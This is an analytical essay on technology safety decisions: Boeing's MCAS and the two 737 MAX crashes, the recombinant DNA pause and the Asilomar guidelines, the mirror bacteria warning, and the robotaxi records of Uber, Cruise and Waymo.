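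Boeing's lawyers told the committee that the company had never hidden MCAS. It had mentioned the system to regulators many times, sometimes describing it as new, and staff from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had watched the stronger version during test flights. But the information went to different offices at different times. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked another FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the change, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

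Pilots of the previous 737 could now qualify for the MAX with a computer course that the FAA expected to take about two hours, and they would not learn that MCAS existed.

### Delegation of the safety checks

The FAA allows some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but they depend on the company for their pay and promotion. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed this to Boeing in the last few months of certification.

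In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they felt undue pressure. At least four employees in this role knew about the ten-second test. The House committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, but none was about MCAS. An international panel of regulators later concluded that if the FAA's engineers had understood the system, they would probably have written one about it. The panel thought that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column.

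### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

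The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The sensor again gave MCAS false readings, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to bring the nose up and several warnings sounded. After 13 minutes the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

One of the missing warnings should have told pilots that the two sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft because a software error tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but decided to delay the repair until 2020, and did not tell the airlines until after the crash.

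In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor caused the plane to push its nose down. Neither notice named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked. In January 2019, Boeing was still arguing that MCAS did not affect what pilots needed to know.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa with no known faults. Its left sensor soon began to give false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

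### The decision to keep flying

In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and said it did not have the data to justify a grounding.

The estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet, so it doesn't by itself justify an immediate grounding. The FAA had to judge the risk during the months before the fix was ready. Boeing had about 3,600 orders when the MAX was approved. If each of those aircraft flew for 25 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 6,000 aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year). If 300 aircraft flew for the six months before the fix, the chance of another crash would be about 1 in 40. Grounding them for that time would have cost airlines roughly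 $2.7 billion, at $50,000 a day for each aircraft, and prevented about five deaths on average.

Keeping the MAX in service was defensible if the FAA's estimate was right, but the aircraft's short record gave reason to doubt that estimate. The fleet had grown from nothing to about 250 aircraft in 17 months, or about 180 aircraft-years, and one had already crashed. At the estimated rate of one crash per 6,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early was only about 3 per cent. If the true rate was nearer one per 180 aircraft-years, another crash within six months was more likely than not.

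These figures are rough, and a single crash cannot establish a rate, but the FAA had other reasons for doubt. That same month, Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS stronger. It also admitted that before approval it had never used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with several failures at once. The FAA could have required simulator training on MCAS, which would have cost much less than a grounding.

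### Were the pilots and mechanics more to blame?

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises it as finding that Boeing set events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Euronews (2019) lists inadequate training and poor maintenance alongside the design flaws. The mechanic's photographs, supposedly of the sensor repair, showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor.

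Better maintenance might well have saved the Lion Air flight, but sensors sometimes fail even when well maintained. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also criticised MCAS for relying on only one sensor. Maintenance does little to explain the Ethiopian crash, because that aircraft had shown no earlier problem.

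The case against the pilots is stronger for the Ethiopian crash because it happened after Boeing's November notice. Ethiopia's final report named MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2022), published comments that Ethiopia had left out of the report. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB argued that MCAS alone had not made the aircraft impossible to recover, and that the crew's response, their handling of engine power and the airline's training were also critical. French investigators objected too. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

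The crew that landed safely in Jakarta showed that pilots could survive the fault, but they had a third pilot who could watch while the other two flew. Three of the four pilots in the crashes had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the fourth, the Ethiopian first officer, had 207. Better pilots might have saved either aircraft, but Boeing had sold a design in which one broken sensor could cause an emergency on an ordinary flight.

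Poor training was also linked in part to Boeing's decisions. In 2017, when some foreign airlines asked about simulator training for the MAX, Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of it. He later boasted to a colleague about how much money he had saved Boeing.

### Can a five-year certification be rushed?

Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. A project that takes years can still be rushed, as when a bridge takes ten years to build but opens without a load test. The five-year approval process therefore doesn't prove that the MAX failed because nobody asked the right questions rather than because anyone hurried.

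Boeing made MCAS stronger in March 2016 without a new analysis of what could go wrong. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test. A safer design was feasible, because Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft, the KC-46A, that resembled the one it announced for the MAX after the crashes.

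| Version of MCAS | Sensors used | Activations | Pilots' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC-46A tanker | At least two | Once | Could switch it off by pulling back on the stick |
| 737 MAX as first sold | One | Repeated | Had to follow a separate emergency procedure |
| 737 MAX after the crashes | Two, which must agree | Once for a false reading | Can override it with the control column |

The MAX therefore meets the definition of a rushed deployment, but it is harder to show that anyone skipped the new analysis of MCAS to save time. The evidence here shows only general pressure to keep to the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 11,000 more from flight-test support and simulator work. It later rewarded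 the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its best evidence comes from Boeing's own documents, which deal more with money than with time. The employees who played down MCAS in 2013 wanted to avoid paying for new manuals and training. In 2012, other employees planned how to persuade the FAA that a modern cockpit alert system would cost too much for the safety it added, and the FAA accepted the argument.

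Competition with Airbus still helps to explain why nobody asked the right questions about MCAS. Boeing had promised airlines an aircraft that their pilots could fly with little new training, and a closer look at the system might have shown that they needed more. The FAA's rules did not require that closer look. A draft review the agency prepared after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

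### What the shortcuts saved and cost

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, ten months in, the crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing almost $19 billion. That was nearly twice the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft in 2011, and almost 50 times the maximum Boeing could have owed Southwest for simulator training.

The MAX entered service in May 2017, perhaps two or three years earlier than the new aircraft Albaugh had wanted would have. The 20-month grounding erased more than half of that lead. MCAS accounted for only part of the grounding, because regulators found other problems during it. Updating the 737 might have been a good commercial decision if Boeing had done it safely.

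The shortcuts saved much less time. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from electronics testing, about a year's work for one engineer. A six-month delay in 2016 to repeat its analysis and connect the second sensor would have been less than a third as long as the grounding. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had been trying to avoid since 2011.

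## Recombinant DNA: a pause that was lifted as evidence came in

Unlike Boeing, which pressed on with MCAS after employees raised doubts about it, a group of American biologists stopped their own experiments in 1974 because they had doubts about them. Nobody had fallen ill, and the biologists had no evidence that anybody would.

The experiments joined DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different species. In the early 1970s biologists were learning to cut DNA at particular points with enzymes taken from bacteria. In 1972 they found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, left "sticky" ends that would join to any other DNA cut with it. They could easily copy the joined DNA using plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry and copy when they divide. A biologist could cut open a plasmid, splice in a frog gene and return the loop to a bacterium, which would soon multiply into millions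 of bacteria carrying the gene. Biologists called the spliced molecule recombinant DNA, and hoped that bacteria would one day use it to make human insulin.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz was also interested in growing the hybrid in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. After Mertz mentioned the plan at a course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a biologist at the laboratory that ran the course, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

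There was some reason to think SV40 harmless to people. It had contaminated early batches of Salk's polio vaccine, so doctors had unknowingly injected it into millions of people, and by 1973 nobody had found any effect on cancer rates. But being injected with the virus is different from carrying gut bacteria that keep copying its genes. Berg consulted colleagues and put off inserting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. In 1972 his group published the first hybrid DNA molecule without having taken that step.

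Other scientists soon made the technique much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined two plasmids that gave resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the risks, he found that the callers had not considered them.

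### The letter and the conference

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- Giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

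The letter advised care, but not a halt, in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed. The 11 signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

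About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. By the second day Watson wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Hardly anyone had produced new evidence about the danger in that time.

The pause had mainly given scientists time to think of better precautions. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, which means working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, and the scientists became keener to agree. The next day all but four or five voted for a provisional statement. Watson and Cohen were among those who opposed it.

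*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It called for stricter precautions at first, to be revised as knowledge improved. It also recommended deferring some experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins.

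### Matching precautions to risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for work with *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
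| P2 | Safety cabinets for work that could spray droplets into the air |
| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows in |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory with airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened form of K-12, with at most one survivor in 100 million outside the laboratory |
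| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness researchers have confirmed in animals or people |

Each experiment needed both a P level and an EK level. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) gives the example of cutting up all of a primate's DNA and putting the random pieces into *E. coli*. Some of the pieces might come from a virus that can infect people, so the experiment required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 strain had been approved yet, so only the few laboratories that met the P4 standard could do the experiment.

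Researchers could use lighter precautions if they learned more about the DNA they were working with. Experiments with random pieces of bird DNA required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. If a researcher first isolated one piece to 99 per cent purity and showed that it had no harmful genes, the experiment could drop one level on either scale.

The EK2 standard was strict enough to make an ordinary accident fairly safe. Singer thought a typical accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped and one in 100 million survived, one bacterium would survive for every 100,000 spills. But ten litres of dense culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 of them could survive a leak. This helps explain why the guidelines normally kept cultures below ten litres when the spliced DNA was known to make something harmful.

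### Relaxing the rules

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out by date:

- **December 1978:** The NIH reissued the guidelines with a procedure for changing them. It lowered the required precautions for most experiments and exempted some of the safest.
- **January 1980:** It lowered the physical containment level for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used.
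- **November 1980:** It reduced physical containment again and simplified the reporting rules.
- **July 1981:** It exempted work with K-12.
- **April 1982:** It reissued the guidelines in a revised form that still required approval in advance for certain experiments.

In 1981 two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary. One of them, David Baltimore, had signed the 1974 letter. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, so Distillations is wrong to say that the rules stopped being mandatory that year.

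The best evidence for relaxing the rules concerned K-12. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. From 1979 the NIH also ran a programme of experiments to assess the risks.

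The safety record was weaker evidence at first. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published, saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. But if one study in 80 caused harm, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies. Researchers had also done much of this work under strict precautions, so the record was little guide to what would happen without them. It became more persuasive as it grew. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of different clones (bacteria or other cells carrying copies of spliced DNA) without a demonstrated hazard. Scientists also learned that species sometimes exchange DNA in nature, which made the experiments seem less strange.

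Most of this knowledge came from tests and carefully contained use. A longer halt would have produced little of it.

### What the pause cost

The formal halt lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, but some of the halted experiments were delayed longer. The Asilomar statement allowed most work with animal-virus DNA only in weakened bacteria, which were not yet ready. By January 1977 the NIH had approved only a few combinations of weakened bacteria and suitable carriers. Researchers who needed them had waited about two years, and many then also needed a P4 laboratory.

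The precautions slowed a wider range of work until the end of 1978, almost four years after Asilomar. At least some of that delay was avoidable, because the NIH took 18 months after the Falmouth workshop to issue looser rules. It might have acted even sooner, because two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of the NIH, admits that the debate at Asilomar moved too fast for people to think such calculations through.

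Patients probably lost less time than researchers did. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that useful products took longer than expected because genes proved harder to manipulate. That difficulty would have caused delay even without the pause. Scientists still made insulin and growth hormone in bacteria within a few years of the conference.

### Was the alarm unfounded?

Watson soon regretted signing the letter. He called the pause "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. He was right that the feared diseases would not appear. Fredrickson replies that Asilomar can be judged fairly only by what people knew at the time. At the conference Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, but being unable to measure them was also a reason to begin carefully.

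Watson had been more cautious two years earlier. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the research led to control of cancer. Watson objected that the victims could easily be people with no part in the research. His objection was also the best argument for the pause, which delayed researchers for a while but protected people nobody had consulted.

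He argued more convincingly that the scientists had frightened the public and invited Congress to take over by announcing their fears. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, and one proposal would have punished violators with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Berg spent so much time opposing such measures that he called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous". But Congress passed none of the bills, and Berg later believed that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. Baltimore thought things would have been much worse if they had kept quiet. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody knows how Congress would have reacted if a journalist had discovered the danger first.

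### Who decided, and what they left out

Berg chose the conference's scientific participants, nearly all of whom had a professional interest in resuming the work. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out the letter but held no formal discussion of it. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge" whether the benefits outweighed the risks, because that was a decision for society. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's main legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than its particular rules.

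Berg answered that 16 journalists had watched the whole conference and were free to criticise it afterwards. Their presence made the decision public, but people outside the conference still had no vote in it. The NIH later added non-scientists to its advisory committee, which had begun with only scientists, and required each university's safety committee to include outsiders.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a better test of whether ordinary people would have chosen differently. In the summer of 1976, its city council halted P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the board's members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. This suggests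 that the scientists had not simply written rules to suit themselves.

The organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg defended this by saying that these possibilities were still far off, whereas biologists were already planning the experiments that might make someone ill. That is reasonable for a meeting that lasted less than four days, but less convincing as a reason to postpone discussing weapons, since a government could misuse the technique as soon as scientists had perfected it. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, and decided that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly developing biological weapons anyway, and a ban in American laboratory guidelines would not have stopped it either.

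### Why the pause held

The scientists who could do these experiments in 1974 mostly knew one another, and some of the leading ones had signed the letter. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that the NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its support. A scientist who broke the pause would also have had trouble benefiting from it, because researchers compete for credit by publishing, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

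Commercial pressure was still weak. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes tension between safety and commercial hopes even before the conference, but Boyer helped found Genentech, an early company in the field, only in 1976. Its shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale in October 1980. By then a voluntary halt would have cost investors money, and the NIH had no power over a company that took none of its grants. Many companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, but the guidelines allowed most work to continue.

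In 2004, Berg doubted that another conference like Asilomar could settle disputes in which people had money or deeply held moral beliefs at stake. Financial interests are also an obstacle to calls to slow AI.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of life's molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune system recognises many germs by the shape of their molecules, so it might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

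As in 1974, the warning about mirror life came from scientists and concerned a danger that nobody had demonstrated. But waiting would hold up less research this time. The Berg letter stopped experiments that laboratories were ready to do, whereas mirror life is still hypothetical, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The mirror-image molecules that might lead to better medicines do not require a living mirror cell.

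The fear about mirror bacteria would also be much harder to test safely. Biologists in the 1970s could begin with a weakened strain whose relatives they had studied for decades, and loosen the rules as they learned more. Biologists today can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but to see how a whole mirror bacterium behaves, someone would have to build one. If it could multiply outdoors, a single leak might be impossible to reverse. The Asilomar scientists thought some experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available, so a ban on making mirror bacteria would fit their approach.

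The main difficulty since the warning has been deciding which research to restrict. In 2025 the biologist John Glass said almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, but Ireland reports that preventing it is proving harder than it sounds. Learning to make larger mirror molecules for drugs may also bring a mirror cell closer, so a narrow ban could come too late, while a broad one could block useful medicines. By June 2026 some scientists were pressing to ban the research or restrict it heavily (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

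*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms. That could help catch a leak early or expose a laboratory that had ignored a ban, but it would not provide a treatment or a way to remove the bacteria once they had spread through soil or water.

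## Robotaxis: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Nobody can observe a whole mirror bacterium without making one, and developers of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, face a milder version of this problem. They can learn a lot on closed tracks and in simulations, but some situations turn up only on real streets, among people who never agreed to take part in a test.

Three American companies took different approaches to robotaxis. Uber put more test cars on the road by halving the number of people watching each one, and in 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise expanded quickly in San Francisco and lost its permits in 2023. Waymo started earlier, spent longer on each stage at first, and was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

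### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance.

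The car did not brake because the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, changing the classification several times. The software used an object's past positions to predict where it would go next, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. So it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, while she walked steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

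The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

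The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo fixed both technical problems within about nine months of the crash, so the safeguard had been feasible.

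That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had a camera pointing at each operator but seldom checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew that some operators were not watching the road.

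Experience may have made the problem worse, because people who watch a machine work well for hours tend to stop paying attention. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times.

Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier, but that did not protect pedestrians. Its testing was rushed, because it had removed one feasible safeguard to run more cars and left another switched off. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph.

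### Cruise in San Francisco

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022, at first only in part of the city and between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That December it asked to sell rides throughout the city at any hour. It already had permits for Phoenix and was pursuing a service in Austin.

San Francisco objected to Cruise's expansion, and its arguments appear in *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023), issued by the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Over seven months, emergency callers had reported 92 driverless cars stopping unexpectedly, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had blocked buses and a fire engine, and one had driven over a fire hose. The city wanted the state to keep driverless taxis out of downtown and off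 the roads at busy times, limit each fleet increase, and publish performance data 30 days before any expansion.

The commission's staff set the protest aside because their rules did not allow objections based purely on policy or attempts to reopen earlier decisions. Cruise argued that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for how its cars drove, and that the city could fine them for blocking traffic. Cruise also had 39 letters of support, including several from organisations for blind and disabled people, who have much to gain from driverless taxis.

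Fortune (2023) reported that the city had logged about 600 incidents involving self-driving cars by August 2023, and that the fire chief had told the commission it was "not our job to babysit your vehicles". The commission approved the expansion anyway on 10 August. Commissioner John Reynolds said in a CPUC (2023) statement that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

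A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the taxi's passenger. The DMV ordered Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

### A crash and an incomplete account

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The driver of the car fled. The taxi hit her at about 18 mph and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

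The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published its findings with those of the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But the car then dragged her because of its own error. Its laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, and the software wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than stay where it was. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not track them.

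After a year of complaints about blocked lanes, Cruise had good reason to want its cars to pull over. But it could also have programmed them to stay still when they might have hit a person, as it did in a recall the following month.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief regulators. Those employees planned to play a 45-second video and let the officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and the Cruise staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident.

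On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (Autoblog, 2023).

Quinn Emanuel, the firm Cruise and GM had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators. Its finding about intent is hard to reconcile with the criminal charge Cruise later accepted. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but left the dragging out of its written report that day and did not correct the omission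 ten days later. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The evidence that Cruise was rushed is less direct than the evidence against Uber. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's safety processes as a whole, and neither identified a test that the company had skipped. But the city had proposed a feasible check, publishing performance data before each expansion, and the commission approved the expansion without it.

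### Waymo's stages

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google. It tested for years with safety drivers, mostly in places easier to drive in than central San Francisco, and opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. According to Waymo (2023), its cars had driven one million miles with nobody at the wheel by early 2023, and in those miles they had two collisions serious enough to report to the police. Until August 2023, Waymo could charge for rides in San Francisco only with a safety driver present. That month, Waymo and Cruise received the same permission to charge for driverless rides on the same day.

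Waymo still enters each new place in stages. In August 2026 it announced that it would start in Germany by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In later stages, Waymo invites people from a waiting list to take driverless rides, then opens the service to everyone.

Waymo now moves through the later stages quickly. It began admitting people from the waiting list in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, and six weeks later anyone there could hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The fleet now drives more than four million miles a week, so it matches the distance of its first million miles in less than two days.

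### The comparison with human drivers

The latest figures cover more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. EVwire reports how many fewer crashes Waymo had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of crash | Fewer than human benchmark | Reduction | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 45 | 94% | About 3 |
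| Airbag deployed | 306 | 82% | About 67 |
| Any injury | 707 | 82% | About 155 |

The categories overlap, since a crash that seriously injures someone also counts as an injury crash. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It has had only about three of the most serious kind, so, allowing for chance, the true reduction in those could be from about 82 to 99 per cent. An earlier edition of Waymo's data also showed 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

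Waymo produces these figures itself, but it publishes the data so that others can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently analysed about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot reports that the institute found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer for Waymo. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that it could not do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

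The evidence for fewer injuries on ordinary city streets is therefore strong, but it has limits:

- **Deaths:** Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. At that rate, 220 million miles would bring fewer than three deaths, too few to tell whether Waymo prevents them.
- **Individual cities:** In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had none, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). An average human driver would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.
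- **Freeways:** The human benchmark on Waymo's data page is for surface streets only.
- **The human drivers:** The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober person in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat.
- **Near misses:** A car that illegally passes a school bus appears in these figures only if it hits someone.

### School buses and freeways

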